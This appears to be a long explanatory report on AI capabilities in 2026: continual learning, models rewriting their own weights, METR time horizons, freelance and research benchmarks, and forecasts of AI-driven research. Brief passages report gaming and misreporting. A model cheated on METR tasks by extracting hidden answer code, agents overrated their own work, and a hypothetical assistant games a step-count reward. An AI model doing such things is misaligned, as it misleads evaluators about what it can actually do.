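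A better test of forgetting used two languages that were new to the model, Manchu and Kalamang. When the model learned both in succession from its context alone, its translations largely fell back to their original level. With three stages of consolidation, it translated nearly as well as when it had learned only one of the languages. This is evidence that the method reduces overwriting, but the test covered only two languages. The framework also solved 80% of ARC grid puzzles, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, but there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had filtered out those that a model of that size could not solve.

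The experiments used small models, with at most about 8 billion weights. Consolidation uses up spare weights, so a model that slept every night for six months would consolidate about 180 times and would need either a large reserve or some way of reusing old weights. Dreaming needs a score that shows whether the model has improved. That score is easy to get from a set of questions with known answers, but most jobs do not come with such a set.

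### Models that edit their own weights

All these training methods change weights by calculating many small corrections. A model that understood its own weights might be able to change them directly. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra found a fault that made the small model repeat itself endlessly and fixed it by changing 0.016% of the weights. The small model's score on a standard set of problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

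Later the same month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model do this to itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, a programming environment where it could read and change those weights, along with its own marked answers to practice problems in mathematics. It could run itself up to 20 times, either to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems or to look at its internal states. The environment blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out every change by reasoning.

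In one session, the model noticed that 96% of the answers it completed were right, but that 80.5% of its answers ran into the length limit before they were finished. It compared its average internal state during finished and unfinished answers, which gave it a direction u pointing from the first to the second. It then weakened that direction in two tables of weights in its eighth layer. For each table W, the change was:

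new W = W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

The layer's output now contained 5% less of whatever distinguished answers that never ended from answers that did. The model's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems that were new to it.

The larger gain came from a series of eight sessions in which the model could also check an edit on reserved problems before submitting it. The model withdrew its edits in five sessions and submitted them in three. The best edit raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. In every layer of a certain type, it added 0.5 to a setting that helps control how quickly the layer discards earlier text.

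The model improved because fewer of its answers hit the length limit. Before the edit, it had repeated a single sentence 549 times in one answer until it reached the limit. The edit made it better at stopping but taught it no new mathematics. The edits also did not build on each other in the way an employee's sixth month of work builds on her fifth. Every session started from the original weights, so the accuracy of the version in use rose only because a better edit replaced a worse one.

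In a second experiment, the intact model partly repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had replaced eight rows of one table with random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of the problems. The model identified the damaged table and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The version with 9 billion weights made edits to itself that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

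Self-rewriting is therefore closer to fixing a fault than to learning a job, but it shows that a model can detect something useful about its own weights and act on it. To learn a job, a model would have to write new skills or a client's preferences into its weights hundreds of times without harm.

### How much experience people and machines need

Even a model that never forgot would make a poor employee if it needed thousands of examples to learn each task. Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people seem far more data-efficient than machines.

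By a common estimate, a child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is very roughly 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many.

The gap in driving is smaller but still huge. The government agency that runs Britain's driving tests says that learners who pass have had an average of about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of practice. Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, the year the company opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 670,000 hours, 10,000 times as long as the learners needed, not counting billions of miles in simulation.

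In video games, machines now learn almost as quickly as people. DeepMind's 2015 program played each Atari game for the equivalent of 38 days, while the professional tester it was compared with had practised for about two hours. By 2021 a program called EfficientZero needed two hours of play to match the human score on a typical game. It learned to predict what would happen next and used the predictions to plan its moves.

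Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever made the remark in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and he considered the gap obvious and fundamental. Patel said that models need far more data than people and are also harder to teach. He pointed out that a senior researcher can train younger ones by showing them code and ways of thinking, without designing rewards for each skill.

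One reply is that people do not start from nothing. As Moravec argued, evolution prepared animals for seeing and moving, which also helps to explain how bees can learn a rule in relatively few trials. A learner driver has also had 17 years of practice at judging distances. Sutskever raised this point himself and accepted it for skills like these, but found it much less convincing for mathematics and programming, which our ancestors never practised. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning.

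The size of the human genome supports his view. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution cannot have passed on nearly as much knowledge as a language model stores, so it more likely passed on a good method of learning and a few useful starting assumptions.

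Another reply is that we should compare a model's training with evolution and childhood together, and its learning within a context with what an adult learns in an afternoon. The best models do well by that standard, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Even the small Qwen3-4B could use an invented fact after reading it once in a prompt.

This second reply is better, and it makes the raw word counts look less damning. A model trained on 27 trillion words can also answer questions in far more languages, and about far more law and chemistry, than any 13-year-old can. In the BabyLM contest, for models trained on no more than 100 million words, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words at the contest's tests of grammar and comprehension. But the reply applies only to tasks that fit in a context window. A model can learn from one example within the window, but training the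 same lesson into its weights still takes many examples and damages other knowledge.

### What would count as a solution

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* offers two useful measures. Suppose a model goes through K stages of learning, one for each kind of work, and let R(i, j) be its accuracy on work of kind j after stage i, with stage 0 being the model before any of this learning. Then:

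backward transfer = average of R(K, j) − R(j, j), for every j before the last

forward transfer = average of R(j − 1, j) − R(0, j), for every j after the first

Backward transfer is negative if the agent has forgotten some of what it learned. If it scores 80% on invoices just after learning to handle them and 60% at the end of the year, invoices contribute −20 points to backward transfer. Forward transfer is positive if earlier experience helps with work the agent has not yet started.

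A convincing experiment would put an agent and several new employees into the same job for six months, with the same work and the same colleagues correcting their mistakes. No engineer would choose the agent's lessons or retrain it by hand. Each month, everyone would do new assignments of equal difficulty, and so would a copy of the agent whose memory somebody erased every morning. Continual learning would be solved if three things happened:

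- The agent improved about as fast as the people.
- Its lead over the erased copy kept growing into the sixth month.
- Its backward transfer did not fall below zero, including on skills the job never used.

The result would also have to hold in several different jobs. It should not matter whether the agent stores what it learns in its weights or in a folder of notes, since we don't count it against employees when they keep notes.

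No published experiment has come close to this. The *Continual Learning Exam* ranks learners in five tiers. In the first, fixed rules determine what an agent learns and how it stores it. In the second, the agent decides these things itself within one family of tasks. In the third, it can adapt its way of learning to an unfamiliar field without its developers redesigning it, and the top two tiers involve doing original research. The *Exam* places current agents in the first tier, with early signs of the second. The six-month experiment would require an agent in the third.

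## Performance in paid work and research

Employees do tasks that last hours, days or weeks, and a model that can learn a small game in a few minutes may still be unable to finish a long piece of work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the ability to finish long tasks with the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person.

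### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mostly from programming, machine learning and computer security, and software can mark them automatically. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, times them on most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the last step is to fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

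P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends as the better guide to how much work an agent can do without review. It comes from the same curve, at the point where (t / h)^k = 1/4, and is much shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so tasks had to be less than a fifth as long for GPT-5 to succeed four times in five instead of half the time.

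Those two figures imply that k is about 0.81. If the curve held that far, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

On tasks at its 50% horizon length, a model may still succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

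### From two hours to a working week

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about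 seven months in METR's first estimate, in March 2025.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If that continued, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, by about May 2028. The rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

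AI performance is hardest to measure on long tasks because METR has so few of them. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate how long the others would take. By May it warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update therefore added much longer tasks, but testing a week-long task on even one person is expensive.

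Equal steps on the chart are not equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some models also cheat. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

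METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. The tasks also come with clear instructions and success criteria, which most jobs lack. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and score much lower when people grade the whole result than when automatic tests do.

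### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent prepares a company's annual accounts in 300 steps, each of which depends on the ones before. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless result is:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance is:

0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.741, or about 74%

The first agent has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error, and the second has an even chance of finishing 693. Reducing the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. This may partly explain why horizons have grown so quickly while scores on short questions, already near 100%, have hardly moved.

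Errors on real tasks don't occur at random like this. If they did, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth. Some tasks include a step that the model can't do, so it fails them however carefully it does the other steps.

An error also does no lasting harm if the agent finds and corrects it. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten mistakes does as well as one that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps. Programming suits agents partly because they can run tests and see what broke. The research problem is to get the same reliability over weeks of work for which nobody has written tests. If the first sign of trouble comes on Thursday, an agent would have to recognize that something it did on Monday was wrong. It would also have to remember why it did it that way, which is difficult for a model that cannot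 yet learn on the job.

### Office work on a computer

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. When university researchers built the first version in 2024, people completed about 72% of its 369 tasks and the best model completed about 12%. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two versions are different tests, so this does not show that Astra has caught up with people, even though its score is close to theirs on the first version. In simulations, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

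OpenAI promotes Astra for office chores such as filling in tax forms, updating customer records and formatting legal documents. AGI Society lists OpenAI's scores on two other tests of agents, 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Astra already had nearly perfect scores in competition-style mathematics and the ARC-AGI-3 games, so this kind of work is harder for it.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its general index of AI ability. Tasks from one organisation are a small sample of office work, but they are a useful check on benchmark scores because nobody designed them to be easy to mark.

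### Freelance projects

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built the Remote Labor Index from projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 projects, worth more than $140,000 in total, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

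An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its result with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. Human performance is 100% by definition, because the professional's own work is the standard. A typical freelancer would presumably score lower, since their work would be worse than the original professional's on some projects.

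The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate was 2.5% when the index came out. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, a budget of $150 per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. Stronger models have come out since, so the best rate is probably higher now.

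Most of the failures described involve poor-quality work. When Fable 5 was asked to redesign an engagement ring around a differently cut stone, it produced a far better model than earlier systems did, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 did worse when it had to draw a client's new bathroom. Its picture looked good because it came from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a set of shapeless blocks.

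A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the fake bathroom, and an AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety made errors of this kind. The Center adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about older models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and today's agents are bad at that. The agents also overrated their own work. Adding a second agent to criticise each draft improved the results.

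The models' success rate on the index did not fall as the projects got longer, which contradicts a basic assumption of time horizons, that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. The models could complete some illustrations and programs that take people hours, but they could not reliably transcribe a piece of music or playtest a game, which a skilled person does quickly. A horizon of a working week therefore describes programming and similar work, and does not show that GPT-6 Astra can do most people's work for a week.

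### Mathematical results of autumn 2026

AI has done best in mathematics, where a computer can check whether a proof is right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society reports that an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra generated the proof, and that OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The society says the result should therefore not count as something Astra can do.

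A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was made with AI, which leaves open how much of the argument came from people, so it is weaker evidence of what machines can do alone than two other results from that month, whose proofs AI wrote.

One of them is the proof that VP ≠ VNP, which settles a question Leslie Valiant raised in the late 1970s. It concerns two similar quantities calculated from a table of numbers. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant of a large table, but nobody had found one for the permanent. On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no such method exists over ordinary numbers,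 because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The next day OpenAI released a proof about multiplying two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations, and decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that the AI-generated proof establishes it is exactly 9/4. For tables with a million rows, n³ is 10¹⁸ and n^(9/4) is about 3 × 10¹³, some 30,000 times smaller, though the exponent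 alone does not show how fast the method would run in practice. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it themselves. The November paper added the proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

These results relied heavily on earlier work by people, who had posed the problems, developed most of the surrounding mathematics and built Lean, and by the companies' engineers, who had trained the models. But the problems had no known answers, so the claim that machines only recombine known answers fails here. In the case of matrix multiplication, a machine that copied expert opinion from the literature would have given 2 as the answer.

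A weaker version of the claim is that machines recombine known *methods*. This may well be true of some of these proofs, as it is of many human proofs. But it is a much less damaging criticism, because mathematicians had failed for decades to find the right combination.

The results are weaker evidence of how well AI can choose research problems, because everyone in the field already knew that these ones were important. No proof checker can confirm that a mathematician's new question was worth asking.

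### Designing experiments

Researchers call the ability to choose good problems and experiments "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it by giving a model a fixed problem in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning, and letting it decide which experiments to run. A second AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote the code and reported the results, so programming skill gave no advantage. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

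For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of the eight tasks, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 40 / 20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, so it matched the experts' results with less than half the computing time. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably ahead, but possibly only slightly. The model's attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, most of it salary.

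The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach a good result is therefore improving much faster than the quality of their final results.

The experts were still better at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest of them began by repeating an experiment to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On four tasks, Opus 5.0 did about half as well when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, which researchers usually don't have in real work. With so few tasks, this drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the version without the scoring method.

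Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the work was. An AI labeller searched the literature for each of 540 solutions by models and found none with an entirely new component. The experts' solutions had none either, as 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% altered one. Combining known methods was evidently the sensible approach with 40 hours of computing, so the test can't show whether models can only recombine existing methods or could invent one when they needed it.

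### Judging ideas in advance

In TasteVal, a model learns from each experiment whether it was on the right track. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement without that feedback. Models read pairs of proposals for AI safety research and chose the better one. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

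Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall average implies only about four correct choices among the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing proposals of this second kind give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question and too little to whether the research is worth doing.

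Newer models have not improved on this. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Astra had just ranked first on a test of easy questions and at controlling robots.

These scores measure agreement with a particular group of researchers, who might be wrong. At first they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements, then kept only the pairs where the researchers felt strongly and gave the two options clearly different scores. A model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have better taste, and nobody will know until someone carries out the proposed research. But a model with very good judgement should agree with experts at least on the clear cases.

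METR's November update supports this, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought much more research was needed.

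The likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check each answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is hard to apply when success is vague or takes years to confirm. METR (2026) found a similar division in Claude Mythos 5.2. It rated the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

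### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, describes giving Fable 5.2 a series of difficult jobs. One was to turn a small USB keyboard with a few lit keys into a games console. As far as Mollick could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read input from the knob, and wrote six playable games on its first try.

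Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and estimated a 20 to 40% chance of success. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students at the end of a semester. He stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them poor service, so the trial doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 can run a business as well as plan one.

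The most revealing job was to recreate a literature course, with 6,000 pages of reading, that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Mollick wanted a website that would make the poetry enjoyable. Fable 5.2 did the research, wrote the text and code, and had other agents check the facts. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which he called "accurate and joyless". When he complained, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm and wording of poems very confidently, without considering what Auden had said about them.

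The model fixed each fault in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not found any of them on its own. Mollick was not sure whether the model had poor taste, its taste differed from his, or his instructions were at fault. A human designer given the same instructions might also have guessed wrong, though most would have shown him a sketch before building the whole site.

Mollick concluded that Fable 5.2 is almost an AGI, which he defined for this purpose as an AI that equals most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he acknowledged, most actual jobs. It is also easier to meet than OpenAI's, which requires a system to work autonomously.

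### What everyday use cannot show

Trials like Mollick's are valuable because they include work that no benchmark covers. But the user chooses the tasks, so these trials cannot show how often a model would succeed at work in general. People learn what a model does well and stop giving it other tasks, so its success rate in everyday use may rise even if the model does not improve. Someone who collects its embarrassing failures will get the opposite impression.

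People also repair what the model gets wrong. The finished Auden website combines Fable 5.2's scholarship with Mollick's taste, and a visitor can't tell which parts needed his help. Mollick thought a few hours of human work a week might make the newsletter business viable. If it then made money, no one could tell from the accounts whether the model could have managed without that help.

Slow adoption, on the other hand, can make AI look less capable than it is, so the number of jobs AI has replaced is a poor measure of how many it could do. A company may keep an AI agent out of its accounts department because of the law, its old software or its insurers, even if the agent could do the work. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how American factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to rebuild the plants around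 them.

Experiments can remove some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Everyone had the same task, speeding up a model-training script, so neither group could choose work that suited its model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the result still measures people and models together, on a single task where success can be measured by timing the script.

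## What experts say is missing, and how their forecasts have fared

Tests show where current models fall short of people, but not how to close the gaps. Researchers hold at least four views on what is needed. Yann LeCun thinks machines must learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data. David Silver and Richard Sutton want them to learn from their own experience instead of human text. Many people at the large AI companies expect bigger versions of current models, with more reinforcement learning and better harnesses, to be enough. Others expect AI to take over AI research and find whatever is missing. A laboratory can pursue all four approaches, but the views lead to different predictions, and we can already check some of them.

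### World models and hierarchical planning

LeCun, who compares AI with house cats, set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its central part is a world model, an internal representation that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. The machine uses it as follows:

1. It turns what its cameras see into a compact description of the situation, s₀.
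2. The world model f predicts what would follow from each possible action: s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), then s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), and so on.
3. A separate module gives each predicted outcome a cost, which is low if the outcome is close to the goal.
4. The machine searches for the series of actions with the lowest cost, carries out the first one and plans again.

The model learns by watching video with parts hidden and predicting a description of each hidden part. It doesn't predict the pixels because nobody can predict how every leaf on a roadside tree will move, and a driver doesn't need to.

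LeCun also wants the machine to plan at several levels, which researchers call hierarchical planning. If you are visiting a friend in another city, your overall plan might be to get to the station, take a train and walk to her flat. Getting to the station means leaving home and catching a bus, and leaving home means finding your keys and putting on your shoes. You can make the overall plan without working out these smaller steps, and if the bus doesn't come, you can take a taxi and keep the rest of the plan.

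Planning without levels of detail quickly becomes impossible. If a trip takes 1,000 small actions with ten options for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A planner that divides the trip into ten stages, each stage into ten steps and each step into ten actions needs 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 short plans. With ten options for each part, every plan has 10¹⁰ possible versions, which makes about 10¹² in total, few enough for a computer to search. Engineers can write such levels by hand for a particular job, but nobody has a reliable way for a machine to learn them from raw sensory data.

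LeCun's main argument for sensory data is its quantity. By his 2024 estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. That was about 50 times the amount of text then used to train a large language model. But children born blind also grow up to reason, plan and talk, so most of those bytes can't be essential to general intelligence.

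LeCun has also made testable predictions. In January 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Language models answered such questions correctly within about a year. In January 2025, he predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use the then-current kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. It is too early to judge that forecast, but nothing in 2026 suggested it would come true.

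LeCun's own approach has produced results on a smaller scale. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from over a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in laboratories that were not in its training data, with a success rate of 65 to 80%. That is impressive for so little robot data, though the model needed about 16 seconds to plan each action. By late 2026, general-purpose language models led the ranking of robot benchmarks. Their success is evidence against the claim that machines need LeCun's design to acquire physical skills, but it does not show that text alone is enough, because these models also train on images.

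### Learning from experience

David Silver led the development of DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system that imitates people can become competent at many things but can't discover what no person knows. They propose an agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, instead of from separate conversations. Its rewards would come from measured results, whereas at present a person typically rates a model's advice before anyone has followed it. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity.

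Go is their best precedent. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned the game only by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. StarCraft was harder, and DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 games between people because reinforcement learning from scratch did not work.

The prediction that learning by trial and error would take machines beyond human knowledge has held up well. Training on problems with checkable answers has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics, including proofs that no person had found. But these systems started from human text, which has turned out to be an excellent starting point. The proposal that machines learn from a continuous stream of experience remains largely untested, because models still don't change their weights while in use.

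An AI can earn measured rewards without achieving what they were meant to encourage. For example, an assistant rewarded for each step its user's phone counts might earn the most by persuading the user to shake the phone. Silver and Sutton suggest using people's feedback to adjust which measurements count, but this brings back some of the human judgement they wanted to avoid.

### Larger models of the present kind

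The case for scaling began with a regularity that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its developers use more computation C:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing computation tenfold multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, an 11% reduction. The formula doesn't show which abilities a model will gain with that reduction, so people who expect scaling to produce AGI also rely on what earlier increases in computation achieved.

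The current version of this view adds reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and harnesses. When asked in the spring of 2026 how far text models can go, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "it is going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Five months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model trained on more than 100,000 chips.

So far this view has the best record of the four. Models have improved at robotics, unfamiliar games, long tasks and reading images without any publicly known break from the basic design. But its supporters have also broadened the view since 2020, when scaling meant larger networks and more text. Scaling now covers almost any improvement that keeps a language model at the centre, which makes the view hard to disprove. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says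 progress looks exponential from a distance and like a series of paradigm shifts up close.

Continual learning is a fairer test of scaling. Brockman thinks it matters little whether a system stores memories in its weights or in written notes, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. He told Stratechery that notes combined with a fairly short context had gone "unreasonably far", when two years earlier people would have expected to need very long contexts. If notes let an agent keep improving through six months in a job, scaling will have passed its hardest test, but the published experiments cover only hours.

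### AI research done by AI

The fourth view is that AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. This view does not depend on anyone knowing what is missing. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, applies the idea to an imaginary company whose systems reach superhuman programming, superhuman research and then superintelligence within months of each other in 2027.

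The best evidence that such a loop has begun comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that from October 2025 the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On an index that combines many tests, the gain rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

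METR estimated that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, but stressed that this was a guess. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also concluded that growth in training computation could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for this.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this figure to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They point out that making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs chips for experiments, and more productive employees do not increase the supply of chips.

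The forecasters' main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

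| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The project's own model, using only runs that match METR's estimate of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Rising benefit to research from each point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

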